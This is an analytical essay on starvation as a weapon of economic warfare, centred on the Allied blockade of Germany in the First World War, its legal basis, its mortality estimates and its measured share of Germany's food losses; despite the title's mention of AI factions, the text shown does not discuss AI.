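# Starving the population behind an enemy's war economy: history, law and the case of rival AI factions

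## How is hunger supposed to weaken a war economy?

Starvation is among the oldest weapons of war, used by armies that surrounded towns and let nothing in. In the twentieth century, governments tried the same thing on whole countries, because the armies they faced depended on the work of millions of civilians. A war economy is the labour, industry, farming and transport that keep an armed force supplied. The reasoning is that if the people who do this work go hungry, the army will eventually run short of shells.

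Starving an enemy's population is part of a wider practice that got the name economic warfare only in the age of total war, according to Harrison's *Economic Warfare* (2023). Harrison quotes Charles Vickers, deputy director-general of Britain's Ministry of Economic Warfare, who in 1943 defined it as an attack on the enemy's "economic fighting power", meaning its power to keep its forces armed, equipped, fed and mobile. Food was one of many targets, along with oil and ball bearings. It is still a target today. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, described cases in Sudan, Gaza, Yemen and Ukraine in an April 2026 article, *The World Agreed to Stop Using Food as a Weapon. It Hasn't*. In June 2025 a UN convoy carrying food to the Sudanese city of El Fasher, which was close to famine, never arrived.

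### Blockade, contraband, siege and sanctions

A blockade stops ships and goods from reaching or leaving an enemy's territory. Heintschel von Heinegg (2015), in *Blockade*, gives the narrower legal definition of a belligerent operation to keep the vessels or aircraft of all nations, including neutrals, from entering or leaving particular enemy ports, airports or coasts. A blockade keeps out grain ships, but it also stops exports, which he notes no other lawful method of warfare lets a belligerent do. Exports matter for food because a country has to pay for its imports with exports, gold or foreign assets, as Kramer (2020) points out in *Naval Blockade (of Germany)*. Blocking fertiliser and fodder also reduces the food supply by shrinking harvests and herds. A distant blockade is enforced far from the enemy's ports, clear of coastal guns and mines. Britain and France ran one against Germany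 from 1914.

Contraband control is more selective, because a belligerent may seize only certain goods, called contraband, on their way to the enemy. Under the rules that the naval powers drafted before 1914, arms were absolute contraband, which could always be seized. Food was conditional contraband, which could be seized only if it was meant for the armed forces. But nobody can tell by looking at a cargo of wheat who will eat it. The *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (1994), a restatement of the rules by the International Institute of Humanitarian Law, normally exempts essential civilian food from seizure. The exemption lapses if there is serious reason to believe that the food will be diverted, or that the enemy would gain a definite military advantage by substitution. Substitution means giving imported food to civilians so that home-grown food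 can go to soldiers. Read broadly, that exception could cover much of the food bound for any country at war.

A siege is the land version of a blockade, in which a force encircles a town or district and controls what goes in. Crimes of War, a reference site on the laws of war, notes that besiegers care far more about stopping supplies from getting in than about stopping exports, and that the law of naval blockade does not apply to sieges. The people inside live on what they had when the siege began and what they can smuggle in.

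Sanctions need no ships or soldiers. They are legal bans on trade and finance with a state, and they can cut food imports even where the bans exempt food, because a government that can't sell its oil may have nothing to pay the grain merchant with. (Iraq in the 1990s is the case people argue about.)

### Denial, coercion and extraction

Any of these methods can serve quite different purposes, and much of the confusion about whether starvation "works" comes from mixing those purposes up.

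Denial means weakening an enemy by cutting off the inputs its war effort uses, including food. The Allied blockade of Germany began as a form of denial, meant to stop war supplies.

Coercion means making a population suffer so that its government gives in or falls. For example, Henning von Holtzendorff, chief of the German Admiralty Staff, predicted in 1916 that submarine warfare would bring hunger and riots to Britain and force it to sue for peace.

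Extraction means taking food from a population to feed one's own side, whatever happens to the people who lose it. Under the Hunger Plan, the Nazis intended to starve some 30 million people in the Soviet Union so that Ukraine's grain could go to Germany.

Denial succeeds if the enemy's armed forces get weaker, even if its government never wavers. Coercion can succeed if hunger creates political pressure that the government can't ignore, even if every factory keeps running. Extraction succeeds when the grain arrives, and the effect on the fighting power of the people who lost it may not matter. Harrison uses the term "economic warfare" only for constraining measures, roughly what denial means here, and excludes coercive sanctions.

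Conley and de Waal (2019), in *The Purposes of Starvation*, count nine purposes, including punishment, flushing people out of hiding and extermination, and stress that several can operate at once. They list the Hunger Plan among the few unambiguous cases of starvation as mass killing. So extracting food was not the planners' only aim.

### From the port to the front line

Coercion works through politics and extraction through requisitioning. Denial involves the most steps. The enemy's imports fall, leaving less food per head. Workers then weaken, fall ill or stay at home, so output drops and the armed forces get less of what they need. Denial works only if every step happens, and the defender can disrupt each one.

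Britain adapted to Germany's blockade in 1917, when it looked likely to lose. It produced only 35 per cent of its food when the war began, according to Broadberry and Vonyó (2025) in *Blockading Britain and Germany during World War 1*. The German navy reckoned that sinking 600,000 tons of shipping a month would starve Britain out of the war within six months, and in April 1917 losses passed 850,000 tons. The prime minister then persuaded the Admiralty to try escorted convoys, and 99 per cent of the 16,693 ships that sailed in them arrived safely. Britain also bought more from North America and less from farther away, which shortened voyages and let the same ships carry more food.

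A defender that can't protect its ships has to reroute its trade or smuggle. Germany bought through neutral neighbours. Syrian government forces besieged eastern Ghouta, a group of suburbs outside Damascus, from 2013 to 2018. Conley and de Waal recount that about 400,000 people there survived partly through tunnels and exorbitant bribes.

Even when imports fall, food per head need not fall as far. Stocks can cover the shortfall for a while, and substitution can cover it for years. British farmers ploughed up pasture, because a field yields more calories in grain or potatoes than in meat and milk from grazing animals. Millers got more flour out of each ton of wheat, and the government restricted brewing. Harrison, following the economist Mancur Olson, argues that no commodity is truly essential at the margin, because there is always some less important use to give up first. Broadberry and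 Vonyó find that British consumption stayed above 3,300 calories a day per "man" (a statistical unit that adjusts for age, sex and work) even in the worst years of the war.

The best-supported step in the argument is that hungry people do less work. In German tests on a group of workmen moving debris, an extra 500 calories a day raised their pace from 1.5 tons an hour to about 2.2, and the men still put on weight. When rations fell below what a job required, Ruhr miners and others unintentionally slowed down and so kept their weight, which means output can drop before anyone looks starved. *Food Supply and Nutrition in the Netherlands*, which covers the Second World War and the years just after, also links poor nutrition to illness and illness to lower national production. But these losses hurt the war effort only if the hungry people are the ones doing the war work, and a government that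 rations food can prevent that by giving a miner or a shell-filler more than a clerk.

A government can also choose which output to lose. The best evidence for this comes from bombing rather than hunger. Harrison reports a British study that compared 21 heavily bombed German towns with 14 that had largely escaped. From April 1943 to June 1944, total output in the bombed towns fell short of the others by 13.7 per cent, but war production by only 6 per cent. German managers had learned to shift the losses onto civilian industry. The army also eats first, and Kramer finds no serious nutritional deficiency among Germany's combat troops in the First World War.

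Harrison argues that denying supplies can work because civilians can absorb shortages only for so long. Those who go without are often munitions workers and coal miners, or their families. For years the war effort looks untouched while their health and equipment run down. Once they have nothing left to give up, the armed forces feel the effect all at once.

The model is plausible, but he admits that its first half is much easier to demonstrate than its second. The only case investigators have tried to trace all the way to lost fighting power is Germany in the Second World War, where war production collapsed after the railways were bombed. That finding rests on ten monthly data points from a period when the whole country was collapsing. He says nobody has traced the effects of hunger that far. He also estimates that at least 80 per cent of what historians think they know about economic warfare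 comes from Germany between 1914 and 1945.

### Who goes without

A navy can reduce the total amount of food in a country, but it has very little control over who then goes short. The economist Amartya Sen built a theory on this gap between supply and hunger. Sen (1981) wrote in *Poverty and Famines* that starvation means some people do not have enough to eat: "It is not the characteristic of there being not enough food to eat." A shortage is one of several possible causes.

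On this view, people go hungry when they lose their entitlement to food, meaning their claim on it. A farmer's claim comes from land, a worker's from wages, a pensioner's from the state. These claims can fail even when there is plenty of food. Sen compares a labourer paid in cash with a share-cropper who keeps part of the rice he grows. The two may be equally poor, but if the price of rice doubles, the share-cropper still eats, while the labourer may not, even if he keeps his job. Prices can rise with no fall in supply because other people have grown richer and are buying more. War tends to cause this, since governments pour money into some trades and not others. Sen argued that the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed two to three million people, was not the result of a food shortage. His argument caused a stir among people who had equated famine with shortage.

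Rationing lets a government change people's entitlements to food by decree. The government sorts people into categories, and the category on a person's ration card determines how much bread they get.

In a hypothetical country of 100 people, each person needs one unit of food a day. The country grows 80 units and imports 20, until an enemy cuts off the imports. If everyone shares the remaining food equally, each person gets 80 per cent of what they need, and everyone, including the soldiers, gets weaker. If the government instead keeps 40 soldiers, munitions workers and farmers on full rations, the other 60 people share 40 units and get 67 per cent of what they need. If the harvest then falls by a fifth because the army has taken farmhands and horses, 64 units are left. The favoured 40 still eat 40 of them, so the other 60 people share 24 and get 40 per cent of what they need.

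| Invented country of 100 people | Food available | If shared equally | The 40 the war depends on | The other 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the war | 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Imports cut off | 80 | 80% | 100% | 67% |
| Harvest then falls by a fifth | 64 | 64% | 100% | 40% |

The country has lost more than a third of its food, and the people who matter least to the war have borne the whole cut. The war economy has not weakened yet, although 60 people are on rations too small to live on for long. Of the 36 missing units of food, 16 were lost from the country's own fields.

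Real governments can't divide people so cleanly, because a munitions worker with hungry children will probably share. If each of the favoured 40 gives away a quarter of their ration, they drop to 75 per cent, the others rise to 57 per cent, and the blockade begins to affect the factories. Whether denial does anything besides kill bystanders depends largely on how much food workers share and how soon.

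### Counting the dead

Few people in a famine literally starve to death. Conley and de Waal note that infectious disease is the leading immediate cause of death, because hungry, displaced people crowd together without clean water. Counting only the deaths that doctors attribute to hunger would miss most famine deaths, so researchers estimate excess mortality, the number of deaths above what they would expect without the war, blockade or sanctions. For South Sudan between December 2013 and April 2018, the best estimate Conley and de Waal cite is 380,000 excess deaths, about half from hunger and related causes and half from violence.

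The expected number of deaths is an assumption, because nobody can observe it. To use invented figures again, say a country's death rate was 20 per 1,000 in the last year of peace and had been falling by half a point a year, and that it is 24 in the fourth year of war. Measured against the last peacetime rate, the excess is 4 per 1,000. If the earlier decline would have continued, the expected rate is 18 and the excess is 6, which means 50% more excess deaths from the same burial records. A falling baseline is realistic, since Broadberry and Vonyó show that female mortality in England continued its pre-war decline through the First World War.

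Estimates of a blockade's effect also depend on what the blockade is compared with. A comparison with peacetime attributes all the damage to the war as a whole, including that from bad harvests and epidemics. Kramer gives a range of 478,500 to 800,000 for German civilian deaths from diseases related to hunger and malnutrition, but regards the blockade's part in them as an open question. Answering it requires a comparison with the same war without the blockade, in which the men and horses were still gone from the farms but ships kept coming in.

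## How did the Allied blockade of Germany work, and what did hunger do to civilians?

British planners expected a blockade of Germany to work slowly. Naval intelligence had studied economic warfare since 1905, and a memorandum from that year predicted considerable German losses, but only over time. The historian Nicholas Lambert argued in 2012 that Britain had planned a quick, decisive economic blow, but Kramer replies that the evidence is sparse and that Lambert ignores most of the documents. In 1913 the Admiralty settled on a distant blockade, and when war began in August 1914, Britain and France set up a blockade line from the English Channel to Norway.

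Geography helped the Allies, because a ship from the Atlantic could reach Germany only through the Channel, which the Dover Patrol controlled, or round the north of Scotland. The Royal Navy's Tenth Cruiser Squadron patrolled the waters between Scotland, Norway and Iceland for three and a half years. It began with eight old cruisers, which suffered badly from winter storms and submarine attacks. Lightly armed merchant ships, which coped better, replaced them, and the squadron grew to about forty vessels.

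Germany's merchant fleet disappeared from the oceans within a week. Of roughly 1,500 ships, the Allies captured 245, 1,059 were stuck in neutral ports, and 221 could sail only in the Baltic. The Allies also cut Germany's international telegraph cables, so German merchants struggled to arrange cargoes on foreign ships.

### Stopping a cargo

The navy could not search every ship entering European waters, so it had to know which ones to stop. Observers and consular staff in the United States and other neutral countries tracked cargoes, sailing dates, merchants, banks and insurers. Clerks used these reports to produce copies of ships' manifests and weekly summaries. British officials also read intercepted mail and cables.

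The navy sent ships it had stopped to Kirkwall in Orkney, or later to Lerwick or Stornoway. Customs officers there recorded each cargo and its origin, owner and intended recipient, and telegraphed the details to London. A committee drawn from several government departments then decided whether to release the ship, unload the prohibited part of the cargo, or send everything to a prize court, which ruled on whether a captor could keep what it had seized.

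Between 1914 and 1917, about 15,000 ships stopped for a search, willingly or not, and fewer than 700 slipped through, according to the historian Eric Osborne's figures, reported in *Starving Them Out* (Dublin Review of Books, 2018). Most of these escaped in the first year. After 1915, a minefield made it reckless to refuse inspection.

### How food became a target

In August 1914 Britain treated food as conditional contraband, which could be seized only on its way to the armed forces. This was in line with the 1909 Declaration of London, which no state had ratified. That autumn the government stated that it did not intend to starve German civilians.

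That position lasted about seven months. In late January 1915 the German government announced that it would take control of all grain in the country. British officials concluded that the state, and therefore the army, would now control any imported grain. In February they detained the *Wilhelmina*, an American ship carrying food to Hamburg, although the cargo's owners had guaranteed that the German military would get none of it. That month Germany also declared the seas around the British Isles a war zone, where its submarines would sink merchant ships without warning.

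Britain and France responded by banning all goods going to or from Germany, and a British order of 11 March 1915 put the ban into effect. They could then stop any cargo bound for Germany, including food for a children's hospital, without having to establish who would use it.

The Allies at first avoided the word "blockade" in public, because the law required a blockading navy to patrol outside the enemy's ports. A British memorandum pointed out that such a patrol would have been useless, since German trade would have used neutral ports. Britain adopted the word openly in February 1916, when it created a Ministry of Blockade. The ministry put the Foreign Office in charge, because the policy now depended on bargaining with neutral governments.

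The blockade began as a way to deny Germany supplies, but by early 1917 it was also a means of coercion, and officials had become franker about food. In a February 1917 report from The Hague, a British commercial attaché described the policy as "starving Germany". Early that year the United States, still neutral, proposed that Britain let food through if Germany gave up its submarine campaign. According to the Dublin Review of Books, Britain refused because a blockade that let food in would not have the desired effect on civilian morale.

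### The route through the neutrals

Germany could still buy through its neighbours. In the first year or so of the war, New York's exports to Germany fell from $90.7 million to $5.8 million, while its exports to Denmark, Norway and Sweden rose from $20 million to $104 million, almost exactly offsetting the fall.

At an Allied conference in Paris in June 1915, the French proposed limiting neutral countries' imports to pre-war levels. Agreements with the Netherlands, Denmark and Sweden followed. Broadberry and Vonyó describe the arrangement as a system of trusts, in which governments and shipping companies promised to import only what their own people would consume, and Britain relaxed its controls in return. Later, British consular officers inspected cargoes before they sailed and issued certificates called navicerts. A ship with navicerts could pass the patrols without delay, which gave honest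 traders a reason to cooperate.

Even under these limits, Dutch farmers could sell their own produce to Germany while their countrymen ate imported food. In the first half of 1916 the Netherlands sent Germany about 5 million gold marks' worth of food a day, perhaps 28.5 per cent of all German imports by value. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, admitted to a closed meeting of politicians that Germany would have lost the war in early 1916 without supplies from the neutrals. The Allies responded by buying up neutral surpluses, and by that autumn Britain had persuaded the Dutch to limit their exports.

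The United States closed most of the remaining gaps in the blockade after it entered the war in April 1917. Until then it had been the neutrals' strongest defender against British controls and one of their main suppliers. Now it blacklisted firms that broke the blockade and controlled the coal that ships needed. From July 1917 it imposed an almost total embargo on the Netherlands. Dutch food exports to Germany dwindled to nothing in 1918.

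Two accounts show American exports to the northern neutrals falling by about half or more between 1915–16 and 1917–18, but they differ on the size of the drop. For the Netherlands, Broadberry and Vonyó give more than 90 per cent, while Osborne gives about two-thirds.

### Who went hungry

The German state divided its civilians according to how they got their food. In 1915 almost 14 million were "self-suppliers", who produced food on the land, and about 46 million depended on rations, according to Howard's *The Social and Political Consequences of the Allied Food Blockade of Germany*. The armed forces were a third group, with the first claim on supplies. A report that reached London in 1917 estimated that some 7 million servicemen received 30 per cent of the grain harvest, while urban civilians, two-thirds of the population, received 33 per cent.

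Meat shows how far apart the groups moved. These are Howard's figures for average daily consumption, in grams per head:

| Group | 1914 | 1915 | 1916 | 1917 | 1918 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ration-card consumers | 145 | 135 | 65 | 48 | 28 |
| Self-suppliers | 60 | 60 | 75 | 80 | 90 |
| Army | 285 | 132 | 160 | 145 | 127 |

Farm households ate 50 percent more meat in 1918 than in 1914, while people on ration cards ate 80 percent less. Soldiers' consumption fell by more than half, but from a much higher starting point. This is close to what Sen's theory of entitlement would predict, since the people with a direct claim on food fared best.

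People with money could avoid the shortages by buying food on the black market. Howard quotes contemporary estimates that a third to a half of all meat, eggs and fruit was sold there, at up to ten times pre-war prices. Workers in heavy industry got extra rations. Kramer reckons that about two-thirds of civilians went short of food from 1915.

The worst period was the "turnip winter" of 1916–17. The potato harvest had failed after bad weather, and people in the cities lived on swedes, which farmers normally fed to livestock. Official rations fell to 1,344 calories a day in autumn 1916 and to about 1,100 by summer 1917. Nobody could work for long on that, and few people tried to, because they added whatever they could grow, barter or buy illegally. (For that reason, ration figures alone exaggerate the hunger.)

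Kramer cites research that blames part of the potato shortage on farmers in the surplus regions, who hoarded potatoes or fed them to animals while the cities starved. The government had capped food prices to protect consumers, which gave farmers a reason to keep their produce off the legal market. Rural districts, especially in the east, refused to deliver their quotas.

Supplies improved after the 1917 harvest, but the diet became poorer in fat and protein. In the second half of 1918, rations provided 94 per cent of pre-war potato consumption and 82 per cent of sugar, but only 12 per cent of meat and 7 per cent of fats.

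Female mortality, which excludes battle deaths, was over 50 per cent higher in 1918 than in 1913. Over the same years, the civilian death rate rose by 71 per cent in Berlin and 76 per cent in Hamburg, but by 43 per cent in rural Bavaria. The influenza pandemic accounts for part of the 1918 figures, but it reached the countryside too. The larger rise in the cities is what one would expect if hunger added to the deaths, although crowding could also have contributed.

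Infants were a partial exception. About 15 in every 100 babies died in their first year in 1913, and the figure stayed between 14.0 and 16.4 during the war. Births halved, from 1.84 million in 1913 to 0.93 million in 1918, and rationing gave pregnant women and infants extra food, so there was more milk for each baby. But among children aged one to five, the annual death rate rose during the war from 13.5 to 21.8 per thousand for boys and from 12.8 to 22.3 for girls.

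### Blockade after the armistice

The fighting stopped on 11 November 1918, but the blockade continued for eight more months. The armistice left it unchanged, and the Allies promised only to "contemplate the provisioning of Germany" as they found necessary. They extended the blockade into the Baltic, which cut off trade with Scandinavia and kept German fishing boats in port.

The Allies were using the blockade to coerce a defeated enemy. They wanted to keep Germany from rearming and to make it sign a peace treaty, and they feared that food would end up with a revived German army or with revolutionaries. In March 1919 Winston Churchill, then the British war minister, told the House of Commons that Germany was very near starvation and that this was the moment to settle.

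Under two agreements, reached at Trier on 17 January 1919 and Brussels on 14 March, Germany would receive food in return for surrendering its merchant ships and paying in gold. Kramer puts the permitted imports at 200,000 tons of bread grain and 70,000 tons of pork, while other accounts give 300,000 tons of grain and 70,000 tons of pork a month. By the time Germany signed the Treaty of Versailles on 28 June, 346,029 tons of grain, flour and fodder had arrived. The Allies lifted the blockade on 12 July.

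Food took four months to reach Germany after the armistice. American shipments had reached London by mid-December, but none got to Germany until March. The Allies spent the time arguing over whether Germany should pay in gold or paper marks, and whether its ships should count towards reparations. The US Congress also barred its relief fund from feeding enemy countries. Herbert Hoover, who ran American food aid, got round the ban with loans to Britain that nobody expected Britain to repay. Howard argues that the delays also served a purpose, since they kept food out until the Allies were confident about who would control it.

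The Germans also caused delays. Their government was slow to give up the merchant fleet because it feared the Allies would keep the ships, and sailors' unions in Hamburg held up the handover. In January 1919 German officials told an American representative that the shortage would not become critical until late spring.

Germany also had food of its own. The army held about 1.5 million tons of grain around the time of the armistice, more than four times the relief that arrived by the end of June. Much of it was in occupied territory or in the east, and Germany lacked the trains to move it. Soldiers' councils, the committees that took over from officers as the army dissolved, moved an estimated one million tons of food to civilians, some of it from the barns of rich farmers. American troops entering the Rhineland reported that people there looked well fed.

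Kramer takes all this as evidence that German authorities neglected their own cities, and he dismisses as propaganda the charge that the Allies starved children out of vindictiveness. He is probably right about the motive. But the Allies deliberately kept the blockade in place to put pressure on Germany, knowing that its cities were hungry. German obstruction helps explain why the relief came in March instead of January, but Germany needed Allied permission to import food because the blockade was still in place.

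### How many people died?

No office anywhere registered civilian deaths as caused by the war, as Antoine Prost notes in *War Losses* (1914-1918-Online, 2014), so every total is an estimate. Four estimates for Germany are cited repeatedly.

The most quoted estimate of civilian deaths from the blockade is 763,000, rounded from 762,796. The Reich Health Office, the German government's public health agency, produced it in December 1918, during a campaign to get the blockade lifted. The office compared wartime civilian deaths with those of 1913 and attributed the whole excess to the blockade. It projected deaths for the second half of 1918 from the first half, which kept the autumn wave of influenza out of the count. The post-war government listed another 150,000 deaths from influenza separately, according to another entry in 1914-1918-Online.

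The figure of 800,000 is not independent support for the 763,000, because both come from German sources from just after the war. The historian Gustavo Corni gave the higher figure in 2012. Paul Vincent and Anne Roerkohl, also historians, had relied on those sources when they used it in 1985 and 1991, though Vincent thought it might be too high.

The figure of 424,000 comes from a 1928 study by Franz Bumm, who had been president of the Reich Health Office when it issued the higher number. His figure is nearly half lower. It covers civilians over the age of one and includes deaths from lack of heating as well as food. Most summaries of the study add about 200,000 influenza deaths. Howard, however, reports that in the study influenza accounted for only 3.9 per cent of the increase in deaths in 1918, or about 10,000 people. That number is hard to believe, because other estimates of influenza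 deaths range from 150,000 to 209,000.

The historian Jay Winter estimated 478,500 deaths in 1997, which is the lower end of Kramer's range. He has also estimated about 300,000 deaths excluding influenza. The two figures differ by roughly the number of influenza deaths, so the larger one may well include them.

Howard calculated from official statistics that there were 474,085 excess civilian deaths from 1914 to 1919, measured against 1913. His yearly figures through 1918 add up to about 403,000, little more than half the Reich Health Office's total on the same baseline. He leaves out the territory Germany lost after the war, but that probably explains only a small part of the gap.

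Howard's method understates the toll because births had fallen by half, which reduced the number of infant deaths. On his figures, roughly 130,000 fewer infants died in 1918 than in 1913, although the risk to each baby had risen slightly. The drop in infant deaths offsets extra deaths among everyone else. Bumm avoids the problem by counting only people over the age of one.

Influenza is a reason to think hunger killed fewer people. Howard attributes 245,299 excess deaths to the eight months after the armistice, 40 per cent of them in November 1918, when the pandemic was raging. That 40 per cent is close to the excess for the whole month, though the armistice came on the 11th. In October and November, about 219,000 more civilians died than in two average months of 1913. If influenza killed between 150,000 and 209,000 Germans, it could account for most of that excess.

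Prost would exclude influenza deaths altogether, because people would have caught the disease without a war, but only if medical care had stayed normal, which it had not in Germany. An American investigation in January 1919 found the usual pattern of a famine, in which infections killed people already weakened by hunger. Some influenza victims would surely have lived if they had eaten properly, but nobody knows how many.

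The *Dublin Review of Books* article defends the higher total of 763,000. It takes the rise in the female death rate from 14.3 to 21.6 per thousand and calculates 237,000 extra deaths among women and girls in a single year. It then adds a guess for the other war years and doubles the result to include men. But the 21.6 rate matches the 1918 peak, so it includes influenza deaths. A toll of around 400,000, with influenza counted separately, has better support. Even that figure covers all deaths from wartime shortages, whatever caused the shortages.

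### Measuring the schoolchildren

Children's growth is evidence that doesn't depend on what doctors wrote on death certificates. Cox (2013), in *War, Blockades, and Hunger*, analysed 590,088 height and weight measurements of German schoolchildren aged six to twenty, taken from 1914 to 1924 in most of the larger German states. School doctors and trained teachers took the measurements, and a German foreign-relief committee published them in 1924. German schools divided children sharply by class, so Cox used the type of school to sort boys and girls into working, middle and upper class.

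Cox then ran a regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. It predicts a child's height or weight from age, sex, state, class and year, and allows the trend over time to differ by class. The table compares children in each year with similar children in 1914. Strictly, these figures describe working-class children, because Cox used them as the reference group.

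| Year | Height compared with 1914 (cm) | Weight compared with 1914 (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| 1916 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| 1917 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| 1918 | −1.8 | −0.6 |
| 1919 | −1.7 | −0.6 |
| 1920 | −1.5 | −0.1 |
| 1921 | −1.3 | −0.1 |
| 1922 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| 1923 | +0.3 | +0.7 |
| 1924 | +1.4 | +2.9 |

Two years into the war, children's growth had hardly been affected. The damage appeared in 1917, after the turnip winter, and was worst in 1918 and 1919. Height recovered later than weight because a child who has been short of food puts on weight first. The average loss of height was 1.8 centimetres across hundreds of thousands of children. That is about a third of the pre-war class gap, when upper-class children were about 5 centimetres taller than working-class children of the same age and sex.

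The war also widened the gap in nutrition between classes. In 1918 working-class children's nutrition reached its lowest point, while that of middle- and upper-class children improved slightly. Cox takes this as a sign that richer families were buying on the black market. Teenage boys did worse than teenage girls, probably in part because they need about a third more calories, so equal shares at home would have left them hungrier.

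The pattern reversed after the war, when working-class children passed their pre-war weight in 1922 and their pre-war height in 1923, while upper-class children were still shorter than in 1914. Cox credits foreign food aid, which went to the poorest children first. The American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker charity that worked with Hoover, started feeding German children in February 1920. By June it had served 44.6 million meals to children and to pregnant or nursing women. The food cost about six cents a meal. Doctors graded children's malnutrition from one to four, and the Quakers fed only grades three and four. Each child got a card, which staff punched for every meal. A meal had about 700 calories and supplemented what the child ate at home. At its peak in 1922, the programme fed about a million children in a day.

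Aid is a good explanation for why the poorest recovered fastest, but the regression has no measure of who received it. Weight had already rebounded strongly between 1919 and 1920, when trade was reopening and the Quaker kitchens had just opened or were not yet open. A better test would have compared children under 14, whom the programme favoured, with those just over the age limit.

The data have other limits. Nobody recorded measurements in 1915. The surviving records are averages for whole school classes, so they cannot show how many children were severely malnourished, and they leave out children who had died or left school. The 1924 figures look less reliable because their margins of error are several times larger than those for other years. The relief committee that published the numbers also had an interest in showing need, although it probably would not have reported such a strong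 recovery if it had been inventing hunger.

The main finding holds up despite all this. German children, especially poor ones, were so short of food that it stunted their growth, which contradicts the claim that wartime hunger was mostly propaganda. *Hunger games* (Cox 2015), the published version of the study, also attributes the malnutrition to the blockade, but height and weight cannot establish the cause. A child who went hungry because the German army had taken farmers' horses would be just as short as one who went hungry because the British navy had stopped a grain ship.

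## Did the blockade cause Germany's hunger, and did hunger weaken its war effort?

German propaganda blamed the hunger on the blockade from the first winter of the war, and many historians came to agree. In their books on the blockade, Paul Vincent (1985) and Eric Osborne (2004) traced the food shortage to it, and Osborne added that it broke civilian morale and so helped to end the war. Kramer complains that most historians who blame the blockade have asserted the connection without testing it. The few economic historians who have tried to measure the blockade's effect mostly find that it reduced the food supply less than the damage Germany did to its own farms.

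### Food from abroad

The Allied blockade could cut off only what Germany had been importing. Vincent put that at a third of the country's food or more. In December 1914 the Eltzbacher commission, a group of German experts, estimated it at 20 per cent of calories, 20 per cent of animal protein and 42 per cent of fats, and concluded that Germany could hold out for years if people changed their diet. The commission had an obvious motive to reassure the public, but Kramer sees no good reason to doubt its figures, and Broadberry and Vonyó also start from 20 per cent.

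Fats were the weak point in Germany's food supply. German farmers had replaced nearly all their oil-seed crops with sugar beet, so by 1912–13 the country was importing 97 per cent of its vegetable fats and oils. Kramer argues that the blockade made very little difference to the supply of fats, because only 5,181 tons got through it in 1917 and 1,928 tons in the first ten months of 1918, tiny amounts beside pre-war consumption. But Germany had imported about 750,000 tons of fats and oils a year before the war, and almost all of that had gone by 1917, so his figures are evidence only that the final tightening of the blockade hardly mattered. Kramer's better argument is that nearly half of the oil-seeds had come from the British Empire, which would have refused to sell to an enemy even without a naval patrol.

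### What happened on German farms

Germany grew the other 80 per cent of its food itself, and its harvests collapsed. Broadberry and Vonyó give output in each year as a percentage of 1913:

| | 1914 | 1915 | 1916 | 1917 | 1918 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rye | 85 | 75 | 73 | 58 | 66 |
| Wheat | 86 | 84 | 68 | 50 | 56 |
| Potatoes | 85 | 100 | 47 | 65 | 56 |
| All farm output | 89 | 85 | 65 | 60 | 60 |

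The army took two-thirds of male farm workers and many of the plough horses. Women, children, old men and prisoners of war could not make up for the loss, and farmers planted less. In Westphalia the area under wheat and potatoes shrank by almost a third, and that under rye by almost a quarter. Westphalia had a lot of heavy industry competing for workers, so other regions may have lost less, though Kramer sees no reason to think they differed much.

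Government policy made things worse. When officials capped the price of one product, farmers switched to another that had no cap. By April 1915 farmers had slaughtered nine million pigs on the Eltzbacher commission's advice, because pigs ate grain that people could eat, but the fields needed the manure. Factories had turned to war work, so farmers found little to buy with the money from legal sales, which gave them another reason to hoard.

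The fertiliser shortage is harder to assign to one cause. Before the war Germany imported all its saltpetre, a nitrate used in fertiliser and explosives, from Chile, and the war cut off this supply. The chemist Fritz Haber had recently found a way to make ammonia from the nitrogen in the air, and Carl Bosch had turned it into an industrial process at the chemical firm BASF. In July 1914 BASF was producing the equivalent of 6,000 tons of nitrogen a year, and it raised output to 200,000 tons after the state guaranteed its profits. By the end of 1915, with the help of another new process, German industry was supplying 90 per cent of the nitrogen needed for explosives and 70 per cent of what farmers wanted.

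Kramer counts this as a success for import substitution, the replacement of imports with domestic production. Broadberry and Vonyó are less positive about the farms, because munitions factories went on to take nitrates that the fields needed, and yields per hectare fell. If nitrate shipments had still been arriving from Chile, Germany could have supplied both explosives for the army and fertiliser for farmers. The blockade therefore caused some of the decline in Germany's own harvest.

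The economic historian Avner Offer concluded that Germans ate less and sometimes went hungry, but did not starve. Stephen Broadberry and Mark Harrison went further in 2005, arguing in a passage that Kramer quotes that there was still enough food for everyone, but it was in the wrong place because farmers preferred eating it to selling it cheaply. Townspeople had lost their entitlement to food, in Sen's sense. Kramer accepts this but replies that food production had also fallen.

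Harrison later estimated that Germany's food supply fell from 90.4 trillion calories in 1913 to 50.6 trillion in 1917. Divided equally among about 67 million people, that is roughly 3,700 calories a day before the war and 2,100 in 1917. Aid agencies today plan emergency rations around 2,100 calories, so equal shares would have kept most people alive. But soldiers and farmers ate much more than an equal share, and people in the cities lived on the rest. Both sides of the argument are therefore partly right, since the total supply fell by almost half and unequal distribution turned the shortage into a disaster for the towns.

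### Dividing the blame

Broadberry and Vonyó work out the blockade's share of the decline by multiplying each source of food by how much of it Germany lost between 1913 and 1918.

| | Share of food in 1913 | Fall by 1918 | Loss, as share of all 1913 food | Share of the total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German farms | 80% | 40% | 32.0% | 72.4% |
| Imports | 20% | 61% | 12.2% | 27.6% |
| Total | 100% | | 44.2% | 100% |

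So even if the blockade caused the entire fall in imports, it accounts for just over a quarter of the lost food. Their full range is 17.5 to 27.6 per cent. Harrison's calorie figures give almost the same split. (He writes that mobilisation caused more than three-quarters of the loss, but his own numbers come to 73 per cent.)

The calculation is crude. The 61 per cent is the fall in all German imports, and food imports may have fallen further, but even a complete stop would account for only 38 per cent of the loss. Animal feed is a bigger problem for the calculation. Germany had imported about six million tons of it a year, and when those imports stopped, the statistics recorded the damage as a fall in German meat and milk. Like the missing nitrate, this makes the blockade's share look too small.

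The Allied blockade caused only part of the fall in Germany's imports. Russia had supplied about a fifth of Germany's imported wheat and almost half of its imported bran in 1913, and that trade ended when the two countries went to war. Germany also needed exports to help pay for its imports, and 5.7 billion of its 10 billion marks of exports in 1913 had gone to countries it was fighting by 1917. Its exports fell to about a quarter of their pre-war level, and Kramer attributes roughly half of that drop to the loss of these customers. The blockade caused some of the rest, and so did the German government, which restricted exports and gave war production priority.

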